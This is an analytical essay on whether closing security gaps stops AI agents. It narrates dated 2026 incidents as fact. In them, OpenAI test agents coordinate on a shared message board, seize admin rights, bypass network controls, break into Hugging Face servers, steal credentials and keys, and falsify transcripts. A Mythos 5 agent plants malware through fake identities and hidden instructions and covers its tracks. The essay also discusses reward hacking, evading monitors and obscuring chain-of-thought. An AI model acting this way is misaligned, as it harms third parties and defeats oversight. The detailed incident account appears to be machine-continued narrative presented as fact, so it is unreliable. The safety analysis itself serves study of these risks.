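Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, made the argument long before the 2026 incidents, in Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*. Suppose an AI searches for the best way to achieve its goal and settles on a plan, X, that its programmers dislike. They add a penalty meant to rule out X and everything like it. The AI may well then choose the plan most similar to X that the penalty misses.

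Yudkowsky imagines an AI whose goal is human happiness. At first it tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. With more computing power, it realises that giving people heroin would work better, so the programmers penalise that. It switches to cocaine. They penalise every drug on the prohibited list, and it starts planning research into a new drug. After several more bans it goes back to helping with the garbage, and it seems to behave well until it becomes capable enough to think of altering people's brains to produce their own opiates.

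Every ban in the story works for a while, but the problem returns when the AI becomes more capable and has more options. Good behaviour after a fix is therefore weak evidence about how the next model will behave.

Yudkowsky was writing about penalties in an AI's goals, whereas a company that repairs a sandbox changes the agent's surroundings. His reasoning still applies, because it holds for any search that can find a substitute when someone blocks its first choice. Likewise, when a government outlaws a profitable scheme, businesses often come up with a similar one that barely complies with the law.

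One commenter on the essay agreed with its logic but doubted that anyone sensible would build a system to maximise something and then list exceptions, since such a design "looks totally doomed". An agent that has learned to score highly and works under a list of prohibitions is close to that design, even though developers in 2026 also trained their agents to behave better.

### Five routes to the same records

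The agent in the earlier example must write a report on customer complaints but has no access to the database. Suppose it has five ways to get the records, each with a score for how attractive it is, given the effort and the chance of success. Telling the manager that it has no access scores 10.

| Route to the records | Worth to the agent | Do the operators know of it? |
|---|---|---|
| A password in a shared folder | 90 | Yes |
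| Another agent that already has access | 80 | Yes |
| An old backup on an open server | 70 | No |
| A test copy containing real customers | 60 | Yes |
| A helpdesk that resets passwords too readily | 40 | No |

The operators delete the password, so the agent gets the records from the other agent instead. The operators then stop that agent from sharing records and remove the test copy. This closes every gap they know about, but the agent takes the backup. The three repairs have reduced the value of the agent's best route from 90 to 70, but the customers' records are no safer.

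If the operators notice and secure the backup, the agent goes to the helpdesk. It tells the manager that it has no access only after a fifth repair. Patching eventually works here, but the operators learn about two of the gaps by watching the agent use them, which is too late if the first use does the damage.

Real operators also don't know how many routes there are. If they have a 90 per cent chance of spotting any given route, independently of the others, they have a 59 per cent chance of spotting all five. With 20 routes, the chance of spotting them all falls to 12 per cent.

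### Schneier's genie

Schneier reaches a similar conclusion in *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, arguing that human language always leaves a goal underspecified. OpenAI can now add a line to its prompt saying that stolen answers don't count, but he argues that a clever agent can always find another unwelcome way to meet the goal.

Schneier also thinks it is too late to control who has such models. The Czech company Aisle reproduced the results of Mythos, Anthropic's bug-finding model, using a smaller and cheaper model with a more sophisticated harness. The Chinese company Moonshot AI gives away Kimi K3, which he considers a rival to the best American models, and anyone can run it without guardrails. He therefore calls every attempt at control futile, including export controls, kill switches and a pause in research. He wants defenders to have the best models instead.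 When Hugging Face was attacked, it had to use a Chinese model to analyse the break-in because OpenAI's and Anthropic's models blocked that kind of work.

The spread of open models is a strong reason to think that the gaps that allow misuse cannot all be closed. It is a much weaker reason to think the same about containment, because a criminal with a copy of Kimi K3 doesn't weaken OpenAI's sandboxes, and a company can still contain the agents it runs itself.

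Schneier's point about language also explains less of the July incident than he suggests. He writes that the model took the easier path because it did not understand the difference between solving the puzzles and stealing the answers. But Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, quote an agent that noted attacking outside infrastructure was beyond the intended scope, then reasoned, "Peers doing it. We should continue." This agent already knew what the prompt meant, so a clearer prompt would not have helped much.

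### Hobbhahn's argument from incentives

Hobbhahn argues that AI companies have strong reasons to stop this behaviour but still cannot. Two of those reasons, according to the essay *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs*, are that reward hacking makes models less usable and is one of the bottlenecks to scaling up reinforcement learning. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, agrees that the problem is unsolved. In *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* (2026), she calls it an open secret among developers that they had long expected such an incident and that even the best of them don't know how to prevent one.

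Heidy Khlaaf, who blames the incident on poor engineering, could reply that the company had left its monitors off and so still had safety measures to try. That is a fair reply about the break-in, but Hobbhahn's argument is about the models' tendency to cheat, which switching on a monitor does not remove.

The essay on reward hacking acknowledges that the same incentives might yet produce a solution. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, describes a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. This made Hobbhahn's "still cannot" less persuasive by December 2026 than it had been that summer. But a model that cheats once in 1,000 tasks will cheat about 1,000 times in a million tasks, and companies have the strongest incentive to remove the cheating that customers notice. Rogero (2026), in *The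 State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, warns that training a model against a monitor of its chain of thought can teach it to disguise its reasoning and keep cheating.

Hobbhahn also worries about speed. In *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate*, Hobbhahn (2026) describes a task in which Claude had to speed up the code for training a small model. Claude made the code three times as fast in May 2025 and 52 times as fast in April 2026. Hobbhahn does not think the tools for monitoring and controlling models have kept up. Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, reports that when a senator asked how long it would be before AI systems communicated in a form people could not clearly interpret, Hobbhahn answered "Minus 12 months". Researchers had already seen an OpenAI model reason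 partly in something other than English. If that becomes common, monitors that read the chain of thought will be less useful.

People who think the gaps cannot all be closed disagree about what to do. Some want agents with better dispositions, some want systems with less agency, and some want slower development.

### Better dispositions

The main appeal of changing what agents are disposed to do is that an agent with no inclination to break into the customer database would leave all five routes alone, including the two its operators had missed. Cotra wants companies, researchers and governments to develop a new science and minimum standards so that models are no longer motivated to cheat. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI model hacks into HuggingFace*, likewise says that better safeguards won't be enough and that companies must fix how they train models, though he adds, "We do not know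 how to do that."

Yudkowsky thought the hard part was conveying what people want. "Poisonous" is one word, but an exact description of every poisonous molecule would be enormously complicated, and a list of examples would leave some out. He expected "do this, but not in a bad way" to be just as hard to specify. Modern models seem to have learned much of this from human writing, since the July agents could recognise an action as out of scope. It now seems harder to get an agent to act on that knowledge when cheating would earn it a higher score.

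Asking a model not to cheat doesn't reliably work. Rogero cites a 2025 test by METR in which a model reward-hacked in 80 per cent of attempts, whether or not the prompt included "Please do not cheat". More encouragingly, OpenAI has since found that the instructions and software in its products greatly reduce attacks on outside infrastructure.

A company would also need to know when an agent's disposition was good enough to rely on. Schneier (2026) notes in *Why AI Needs a "Genie Coefficient"* that there is no agreed way to measure how far a system behaves like a genie.

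### Less agentic systems

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, of the Université de Montréal and the research organisation LawZero, proposes removing goals from the most powerful part of the system. His design, called Scientist AI, centres on a Predictor that has no goal of its own and estimates how likely events are and what an action would lead to. A separate scaffold receives the goal, makes a plan and proposes actions. Before a consequential action, the system consults the Predictor about likely benefits and harms, then applies fixed safety criteria to decide whether to proceed, ask a human or do something safer.

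If the scaffold proposed installing a software patch, for example, the Predictor could estimate the chances that the patch would repair the flaw, interrupt an essential service or introduce a new weakness. Lu and Bengio explain that training rewards the Predictor for estimates that fit the evidence, never for the effects of those estimates. It should therefore have no incentive to skew a forecast to bring about a result it prefers.

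The Predictor also learns from text that developers have labelled by source. When a company states that its product is safe, the Predictor learns that the company said so and has to estimate separately whether the product is safe. Bengio hopes this will keep it from adopting the aims of the people who wrote the text. He suspects that today's models pick up some of their bad behaviour by imitating human drives.

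But the scaffold still has a goal. If it can submit one plan after another until the Predictor approves one, it is in effect searching for the Predictor's mistakes, and the problem of the nearest unblocked strategy returns. Suppose the Predictor wrongly approves one harmful plan in 1,000. A scaffold that submits 1,000 different harmful plans has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one approved, if the mistakes are independent. Operators could limit the number of attempts or call in a human after a few refusals. Lu and Bengio also surround the Predictor with independent checks, access controls and monitoring that the agent cannot reach.

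### A slower pace

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of the AI industry, complains in *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace* that the industry deals with each new problem by "afterthought, rather than forethought". He wants companies to slow down or pause until security and safety have caught up. He acknowledges that the test showed something close to the worst OpenAI's models could do, but he still expects more like it. He thinks companies will slow down only if the law makes them pay for the harm they cause.

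Slowing AI development could help even if some gaps always remain. Suppose better models reveal ten new gaps a year and operators can close six, so the backlog grows by four a year. If development ran at half the speed and revealed only five, the backlog would shrink by one a year. This works only if operators keep closing six a year, and a company that slows down to save money might not.

The usual objection to a pause is that rivals would carry on. Liu reports that Senator Joni Ernst told the September hearing, "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause". Senator Ruben Gallego doubted that China's government, which restricts the internet so severely, would let rogue agents loose in its own economy. Schneier's objection, that a pause cannot recall models people have already downloaded, is harder to answer. But a company that delays its next model at least puts off having to contain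 it.

### When the agent is willing to stop

The argument against patching assumes that an agent will keep pursuing a result after someone blocks its way there. One reason to expect this, according to Astral Codex Ten, is that companies train models on coding, hacking and games to make them better agents, and this training instils goals based on success. The agent comes to "want" to complete its task, to repeat the kinds of actions that worked before and to gain abilities that make it more successful.

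Some agents do stop, however. In the tests that Anthropic had accidentally connected to the internet, agents were told they were in a simulation. Lu and Bengio report that an older Claude model carried on after recognising that its target was probably real, while a newer one, in a separate incident, concluded the same and stopped without any outside control forcing it to.

OpenAI's agents had little reason to report that an exercise was impossible. The newsletter EHO Musings points out that their test clearly defined success but gave them no satisfactory way to fail. By its account, METR concluded that at least 30 per cent of the exercises could not be completed using the required flaw, but an agent that said so could expect a score of zero.

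In the database example, the agent kept looking because an honest report of failure was worth only 10. If it were worth 75, and the operators had dealt with the shared folder and the other agent, the best remaining route would be the backup, worth only 70. The agent would then tell the manager that it had no access, even though the backup was still open and the operators didn't know about it. Operators therefore need to close only the routes the agent would prefer to stopping. Gans and Holden (2026), in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, conclude that when agents can erase the evidence, deterrence must come either from making concealment harder or from reducing what agents gain by breaking rules, for instance by giving them credit for stopping.

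Giving agents too much credit for stopping would lead them to give up on work they could have done. It is also hard to teach an agent when to stop. The essay *Simulated Users & Sad AIs* describes a hypothetical developer who asks a model to edit a file that doesn't exist and rewards it for saying so. The model may learn to recognise this type of exercise without learning more generally when to give up.

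Companies also have a commercial reason to be cautious about making agents quicker to stop. Customers will pay for persistence, the same trait that makes an agent hard to contain. OpenAI describes persistence as valuable in its technical report, even though it can make misalignment worse. Interconnects AI, a newsletter on AI research, expects persistent models to get more out of additional computing power, which matters most on the hardest problems.

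### When the routes run out

The argument also holds only if the agent can keep finding routes. Yudkowsky contrasts the real world with noughts and crosses, where a programmer who forbids the centre square can check the other eight and be certain that none of them is equivalent to it. A company network is far too complicated to check this way, but its operators can simplify it, for example by taking away agents' network access. According to the Coalition for Secure AI, the agents in most of the incidents it reviewed used network access that people had given them, either on purpose or through a configuration error, rather than escaping a sandbox.

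Yudkowsky recommends specifying what an AI may do, since a list of what it may not do will always be incomplete. A network rule that permits connections to three named services blocks every other destination, including those nobody thought of. But an agent can still get out through a permitted service, as OpenAI's agents did through the package service.

Rogero finds general agreement that making tests harder to exploit reduces reward hacking, though more capable models also find more ways to cheat on hard tasks. Studies disagree about whether more capable models cheat more often. On the SpecBench benchmark they cheated less, while a report by the software company Cursor found that they cheated more, except among OpenAI's GPT models. A more capable agent may have more ways to cheat and still use them less often.

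## Whether closing a gap stops the agents: the Hugging Face incident

There is one well-documented test of whether patching stops agents. On 5 and 6 July 2026, OpenAI repaired the package service that its agents had been misusing. By 8 July, agents had set up a new message board on the repaired service and found a new way to reach the internet through it. Three days later, they broke into Hugging Face.

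The story starts in the spring, with agents that were still in training and had no interest in Hugging Face or in each other.

### Notes on the package service

OpenAI has traced the first file that an agent left on the package service to 20 April. On 8 May, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using documents from several Google Drive links, but it had no internet access, which made the task unintentionally impossible. The agent kept looking for a solution and tried to reach the internet through the package service. The attempt failed but accidentally left another file there.

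Four days later, a different agent needed a protein database file it could not reach. It reasoned that an agent in another sandbox might have a copy, and left a note on the service: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" In its chain of thought, the agent rated the idea "likely no". But other agents began finding such notes the next day, and used their shared login to add their own.

By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in the service to reach the internet, with help from information on the board. On the same day, agents in an unrelated job that had some permitted web access found six Hugging Face login tokens that users had exposed online. They used the tokens to write to the site and to build a relay there for reaching other sites. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July break-in, which happened more than six weeks later.

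The internal team that noticed the message board in late May also saw cases of forbidden internet access, so someone at OpenAI knew of both gaps by the end of the month. OpenAI has not explained why the team's observation led to no further action. In August, the company wrote that it was still reviewing the practices that had shaped its response.

### The alert of 27 June

The test that led to the break-in was called ExploitGym. In each exercise, an agent gets software with a specified flaw and has to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden string of text, known as a flag.

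On 26 June, agents working on ExploitGym gained administrator rights over the package service. They created accounts for themselves, and within three days they could run their own commands on the service. The security alert came a day after they gained those rights, on 27 June. Responders found the message board and worked out that agents were using the service to get into the rest of the network, but still advised letting the run continue.

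This looks like the worst of the missed warnings, because the responders had correctly identified the problem. In May, a team had seen some odd behaviour during training. By late June, responders knew which test was involved, which service the agents were using and roughly what they were doing with it, but the agents kept their administrator rights for another eight days.

The Axios article *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reported that OpenAI had "missed and failed to act on several warning signs". OpenAI published two accounts on 26 August. It wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in its blog post that they "should have".

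### The repair and what replaced it

Late on 4 July, the volume of agent activity brought the package service down. The next day, responders found an account that no human had authorised and software that the agents had installed. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and brought up a rebuilt copy on 6 July. They stopped giving new jobs the shared login, blocked the route that had led to administrator rights, and restricted the kinds of request that agents could make. OpenAI also reported the flaw to the company that makes the software.

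Rebuilding the service erased the message board, but only as a side effect. The people leading the response did not know the board mattered, so they had little reason to design a repair that would prevent another.

At first the repair seemed to work. Three attempts to reach outside addresses through the service failed on 6 July. The next day OpenAI let its hacking tests restart, and researchers began launching tens of thousands of agents, many of which ran for days. The earliest run in METR's data began at about 21:00 that day (all times are in UTC), though others may have started earlier. At 00:06 on 8 July, an agent reached a public bug-tracking page on the open internet.

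| What agents had before the repair | What the repair did about it | When agents had it again |
|---|---|---|
| A shared message board | Erased it as a side effect and withdrew the shared login | 8 July |
| A way to the internet | Blocked some paths and restricted requests | 8 July |
| Administrator rights over the package service | Blocked the route they had used | 13 July |

The repair lasted longest against the problem the responders meant to fix, which was agents having administrator rights. Agents tried to regain those rights on 9 July and failed, and they needed another previously unknown flaw to succeed four days later. The message board, which had depended on the shared login, was much easier to replace because an ordinary feature of the service could serve the same purpose without a login.

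The agent that founded the new board called itself PHASEONE10841, after its exercise. According to METR, it did not know that other agents had already started a smaller board that afternoon. So agents had come up with the idea at least twice in one day, on a service that OpenAI had just wiped. But OpenAI had trained the main model involved during the weeks when the first board was in use, and wiping the service could not remove anything the model had learned.

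PHASEONE10841 posted its first message at about 23:00 on 8 July, asking for ideas about an exercise it had concluded was impossible. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

### What the agents were looking for

Within an hour of that first message, an agent suggested that the flags could be calculated without doing the exercises. Another agent later confirmed that this worked. From then on, agents on the board could produce the right answer to any exercise, including the impossible ones.

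The agents had read the research paper that describes ExploitGym, and concluded that the scorer would also check how an agent had obtained its flag and fail any agent that had not used the specified flaw. So they did not hand in the answers, and set out to learn how the scorer worked and how to fool it.

OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check. METR believes the agents could have earned full marks just by submitting the calculated flags. According to OpenAI, nothing they did afterwards, including the break-in, improved their scores.

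About ten hours after the board began, an agent joined that had the same exercise as the board's founder but a much larger budget. The founder passed on its notes, and the new agent began assigning work to other agents. METR estimates that the new agent issued about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Its main projects aimed to make a cheat look like an honest solution. But the founder was the first to ask whether anyone had a login for Hugging Face, where it had noticed a restricted collection of AI agents' attempts at a similar test.

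In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described the motive a little differently, writing that the models had broken in to obtain test solutions. METR later looked at 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for recruitment. Of these, 97 showed interest in the scorer, and 89 in finding solutions or records of other agents' attempts. For around 60 per cent, the main motive was to learn about the scorer, and for roughly 30 per cent, it was to find solutions or records.

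An AI model sorted the agents into these groups, and METR's investigators did not have time to check its work carefully. The motives also overlap, since the record of an old attempt might contain a solution, a clue about the scorer or both. The agents clearly wanted to pass the test, and most of them probably cared more about the scorer than about the answers. Some were only hoping to find something useful. The agent that handed out much of the work hoped that Hugging Face's servers might be connected to the exercises. It seemed to lose interest when other agents found no sign of a connection.

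### The break-in

Some of OpenAI's barriers worked, but only briefly. On 9 July, an agent that had taken control of the machine running its sandbox tried to connect to the internet, but network controls blocked it. The agent then bypassed them through the package service. Other agents took over an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, had left open to anyone. The application gave them easier access to the web than the package service did, and they later used it as a base for the attack. They did not breach Modal's own platform.

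On the morning of 10 July, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face tokens in a public dataset and posted them to the board. For the rest of the day, agents mostly tried ordinary methods, such as opening accounts and requesting access to private datasets. Hugging Face's systems sometimes blocked them as bots.

That changed early on 11 July, when the same agent found a flaw that made a Hugging Face server disclose confidential data, including live credentials. About 20 per cent of the agents on the board had taken some part in the attack before this, and the share rose above 90 per cent over the following hours. Just after 16:00, agents ran their own commands on a Hugging Face server for the first time. They eventually ran code on 41 of the company's production servers, downloaded four private code repositories, and took credentials for its cloud accounts, private network and internal messaging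 system.

Roughly 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had launched used the board, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack, while a few read the board and declined to take part. About 95 per cent of the agents on the board ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and nearly all the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale.

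At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents suddenly stopped running, including all eleven that METR's analysis had identified as the attack's most important coordinators. METR does not know why, but thinks an outside process probably killed them, because the agents had not been discussing many of their budgets running out at the same time.

Traffic on the board fell sharply, but the attack continued. That afternoon, the remaining agents collected credentials from Hugging Face servers in four cloud regions, and shortly before 01:00 on 13 July they downloaded the company's source code. Losing every major coordinator had slowed the agents, but those that remained could still use the credentials and methods already on the board.

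Hugging Face ended the attack later on 13 July by cutting off the agents' access. Some agents noticed that their credentials no longer worked. At least one took the errors for a maintenance problem and decided to wait.

When Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it did not yet know whose agents had attacked it. The company wrote that an autonomous AI system had carried out the intrusion from start to finish. Hugging Face's AI-assisted monitoring had raised the alarm, and its staff had reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. They suspected either a commercial model with its safeguards defeated or an open model with none. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the day after the disclosure as a worried customer, to find out whether the attacker had reached any of OpenAI's data.

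### OpenAI's own cluster

Meanwhile, the agents had returned to the package service. On 13 July, they stole the digital key that the service used to approve administrators and made themselves administrators again. OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity until 19 July.

By then, agents were moving through OpenAI's research network. They used a recently published flaw in the Linux operating system to take control of a machine that the package service ran on. Agents also read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool.

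A separate test run on the same day used a different model. It belonged to the same family as Astra, OpenAI's next model at the time, but its later training was different. Agents running on this model found the stolen key and code for using it, which earlier agents had left in a part of the package service that anyone could read. The new agents used them to become administrators, and according to OpenAI this also led to control of a research computing cluster.

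These agents did not need to find a new flaw in the service, because earlier agents had created a gap for them. Neither fixing the flaw that had exposed the key nor taking the original model out of service would have closed this gap, since the key would still have worked. OpenAI would also have had to replace the key, and to do that it needed to know that somebody had stolen it.

The alert came at 12:03 on 19 July, and responders began stopping the test at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read the 956 secrets, took over the machine that ran the package service, created a new administrator account and replaced parts of the test's infrastructure. At 17:34, one agent solved its exercise the way the test's designers had intended.

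OpenAI's estimate of how early its current monitors would have raised the alarm is encouraging, but the response to earlier warnings complicates the case for monitoring. The tools it had at the time gave warnings on 27 June and 19 July. The run continued after the first warning, and agents had most of an afternoon to act after the second.

During the clean-up on 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created and disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages. They also found Hugging Face credentials in files that agents had stored with another company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials during its own response, which helped to show that it and OpenAI were investigating the same incident. OpenAI made its role public on 21 July.

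OpenAI's staff reported by 23 July that they had shut down every job using the main model's family. On 29 July, they found another version still running.

### How good the evidence is

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR carried out the outside investigation with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. OpenAI did not pay them but gave them free use of its models, which METR estimates was worth about $400,000.

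For the first two visits, they had at most about 285 transcripts of agents' reasoning and actions. A check by OpenAI indicated that these covered only around 30 per cent of the relevant activity. OpenAI then ran a simple search for every agent that had touched the main board, which brought the total to about 1,300.

To test whether this larger set was complete, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to its author. They found the exact action behind 93 and a likely author for six more. METR therefore believes it had slightly over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board. The counts of agents and messages are among the best-established facts about the incident.

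Agents also falsified entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts. As far as METR could tell, all of the falsifications were small-scale.

The findings about what agents were thinking are less certain. Most transcripts were very long, often millions of words or word fragments, so the investigators could read only selected passages. They gave most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. One of these AI analysts overlooked a lot of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysts also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. METR worries that this made the attackers' reasoning look more innocent than it was, or their teamwork more impressive. METR found no case of an analyst lying, but was not confident that it would have noticed.

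METR defended the method by arguing that nobody could have examined so much material in the time available without AI. That seems right, but the method is still an awkward way to investigate a model that had just cooperated with others in work it recognised as out of bounds.

The investigation also covered only part of the incident. It officially covered 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all of its data came from after the restart. The investigators saw only one transcript from before OpenAI wiped the board, so they could not check OpenAI's account of the notes in May, the handling of the June alert or the design of the repair. The compromise of OpenAI's own cluster fell outside the investigation's dates. Axios relied on OpenAI's technical report, so its coverage does not independently confirm OpenAI's account. That account is more credible for being detailed and often embarrassing to the company,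 but the evidence on the missed warnings still comes from OpenAI itself.

### Partial repair and the missing comparison

The July repair closed particular routes but left in place a service that every agent shared and that could reach the internet. It also did nothing about the agents' reasons for looking for such routes. Within about a day of the restart, the agents had regained both the board and internet access. This supports Cotra's warning that securing test environments alone is a losing battle, at least when operators fix one fault at a time and then rerun the same kind of test.

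The incident is weaker evidence against repairs in general, because the people who designed this repair did not understand what the agents had been using the service for. A team that knew about the message board might have asked what else on the service could carry a message, or whether agents needed a shared service at all.

The board also made each repair less likely to last. A repair that stops all but one of 10,000 agents leaves only that one to deal with, unless it can tell the others how it got through. In July, one agent found the tokens and the first serious flaw at Hugging Face, and hundreds of others used what it had posted. Preventing the agents from communicating might have limited the damage more than fixing any single flaw.

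Nobody gave the same agents the same exercises in full isolation, with no shared service to reach, or stopped the run at the first clear warning. Either comparison would have settled whether closing a gap stops the agents.

An early shutdown on 27 June would have removed the agents' administrator rights sooner, and an investigation might have revealed how important the board was. But OpenAI halted some of its tests after the outage, and the trouble returned when they restarted. Stopping the June run and restarting it with the same service might only have changed the date of the break-in. The mass exit on 12 July is the closest thing to a shutdown during the attack, but it was accidental and incomplete, so it is weak evidence of what a deliberate shutdown would have achieved.

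Full isolation looks more promising. The package service was the agents' main way out, and when one agent tried to reach the internet without it, the network controls blocked the attempt. But this was only one attempt, and the agent had no need to keep trying because an easier route was available. OpenAI later removed the service from its sandboxes, but this does not show whether isolation works, because the company also blocked ExploitGym and shut down the main model within days.

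The case also cannot show how often repairs succeed, because it became famous after one had failed, and repairs that work do not lead to investigations. OpenAI says it has patched the vast majority of the reward hacks it has observed. Some of those patches may only have moved the cheating elsewhere, as the July repair did, and others may have ended it.

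## Whether agents seek out gaps or are pushed into them

The agent that broke into the customer database to finish its report might never have looked for a password if its manager had given it access. In that case the missing access pushed it into the gap, and managers could prevent most such break-ins by setting tasks that agents can do. But the agent might have used the password anyway, because the account it opened exported records faster than the agent's own. Setting tasks that agents can do won't stop an agent that seeks out gaps in this way.

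Several conditions pushed OpenAI's agents toward gaps in July 2026. Many had impossible tasks, some had days to work on them, and none had the instructions that come with OpenAI's products. Most of those on the message board also ran on the same unusually persistent model.

### Tasks that nobody had solved

ExploitGym, the hacking test behind the break-in, has 898 tasks. OpenAI found that no model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of them in its internal tests. Those 198 made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one of the other 700.

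OpenAI seems to have counted each task once, however many agents discussed it. If so, agents discussed at most 213 different tasks, and a model had solved no more than 15 of them before. The count leaves out agents that cheated without telling anyone. An agent that found a shortcut in its first hour had no reason to ask for help, so the ratio is better evidence about which agents were stuck than about which cheated.

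The number of unsolved tasks may also understate the number of impossible ones. According to METR, the test's developers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks (roughly 270 to 360) are impossible to complete with the specified flaw. If they are right, models must have produced correct answers to at least 70 impossible tasks, perhaps by getting the answer in some other way. Agents would then have already cheated on some of the 700 "solved" tasks.

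Even so, a ratio of 47 is hard to account for unless difficulty mattered a great deal. METR explains how difficulty could lead agents to the board. An agent with an impossible task searches widely for a way to fool the scorer. Because the tasks involve flaws in existing software, the agent often thinks of downloading a different version, which takes it to the package service where other agents were leaving messages.

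But most agents with unsolved tasks probably never used the board. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. If there were 20,000, spread evenly over the tasks, about 4,400 had an unsolved task, yet only about 1,200 agents in total used the board. Some of the others may have looked for shortcuts alone.

### More time to look

OpenAI gave its agents different amounts of reasoning, some far beyond what its customers can use, and reports that agents were more likely to join the board at higher levels. Its models rarely gave up on a task, and they often turned to more out-of-bounds methods as they went on.

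An agent that runs for longer has more chances to overstep, so it could be more likely to do so even if its underlying tendency stays the same. An agent with a 1 per cent chance of overstepping in any given hour has a 10 per cent chance of doing so within ten hours, and a 52 per cent chance within three days. The tendency could also strengthen as the agent runs out of legitimate approaches. OpenAI's remark about increasingly out-of-bounds methods fits this second explanation better, but either would make participation rise with effort.

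Running time is also hard to separate from difficulty, because an agent stops once it solves its task. Agents still working on the third day will mostly have tasks they can't do. OpenAI set the levels of effort itself, which helps, but the comparison is fair only if agents at every level had a similar mix of tasks and models.

By the time the agent that founded the main board posted its request for help, it had concluded that its task was impossible. But METR found that about seven hours before posting, it had begun testing whether the package service could help it cheat. So it may have started looking for a way to cheat before it was sure that it couldn't complete the task honestly, though it may already have been struggling.

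### Scoring rules and prohibitions

Agents in ExploitGym were told they would fail if they broke the rule against other methods. An agent that optimizes only for its score can get around such a rule by hiding how it found the answer, as many on the board were trying to do.

The instructions for Codex, OpenAI's coding product, focus more on conduct, encouraging the model to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks infrastructure outside its task while working on ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the Codex instructions and software could cut that rate by more than 99 per cent compared with the simpler prompts OpenAI uses for research models.

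This is a very large effect on a test that includes many impossible tasks, so being stuck does not make an attack inevitable. But because OpenAI changed the instructions and the software together, the result does not show how much the wording contributed. OpenAI had also locked away the main July model by 23 July, so it probably ran the experiments on other models. In METR's older test, a plain request not to cheat made no difference, which suggests that wording alone may not be enough.

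Some agents also break rules that they have recognised, so missing rules cannot explain every case. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes GPT-5.6 Sol raising concerns in its reasoning about a prohibited action and then carrying it out. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, recognised the rules but made exceptions for itself.

### The British tests of July 2026

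Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had its own incident two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. To compare a new simulated network with one it already used, it gave agents based on seven models the task of finding protected data in the networks, over 122 runs. AISI had left internet access open and the hacking filters off, and its instructions did not mention deception.

Between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5, another Anthropic model, took 17 of them.

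The worst sequence involved a Mythos 5 agent and a public software project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. According to AISI's technical paper, which Willison quotes, the agent seems to have wrongly believed the project was connected to its task. It proposed a change containing malicious code and created false identities to get the change approved. It also emailed the project's two maintainers under invented names and left hidden instructions for other people's coding agents.

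Somebody then warned publicly that the change contained malware. The agent denied it and used a second account to post a favourable review that looked independent. It also edited its earlier activity to look harmless. A suspicious member of the public ran the code in an isolated environment, which the agent was briefly able to access. The attempt lasted about 34 hours and failed when a maintainer refused the change. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

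An agent also left public messages on GitHub offering to work with others on the same challenge. Later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. AISI's security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from, and staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert.

The mistake in AISI's prompt pushed some of these agents into gaps by making the task look impossible within the permitted scope. AISI thinks there is good reason to believe that near-impossible tasks make models more willing to break rules. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, which AISI published a week before the incident, describes an earlier example from a test that AISI had accidentally made impossible. The model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own testing infrastructure, and this set off a security alert.

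But in other July runs, the agent overstepped even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the task as intended. These runs are the strongest evidence from either incident that agents seek out gaps when they have an honest alternative. They are not conclusive, because the task was hard and the agent may have overstepped because it could not find the intended solution. Comparing how often agents overstepped with and without the faulty prompt would help, but AISI's public summary does not give those rates.

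The results for each model are clearer:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 overstepped in 21 per cent of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3 per cent. If the two models were equally prone to overstep and the runs were independent, there would be only about a 2 per cent chance of Mythos 5 accounting for at least nine of the ten bad runs. The other five models never overstepped, but this is weak evidence that they are less prone to it, because they had only about nine runs each. Even if all five overstepped as often as GPT-5.6 Sol, the chance of no incidents in their 44 runs would be more than a quarter.

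But the runs weren't independent, because later agents used accounts an earlier agent had left behind. AISI says most of the 19 actions came from one sustained line of activity by one agent. Mythos 5 may be more inclined to overstep than GPT-5.6 Sol, or a single bad run may have led to several others.

### Agents that copy each other

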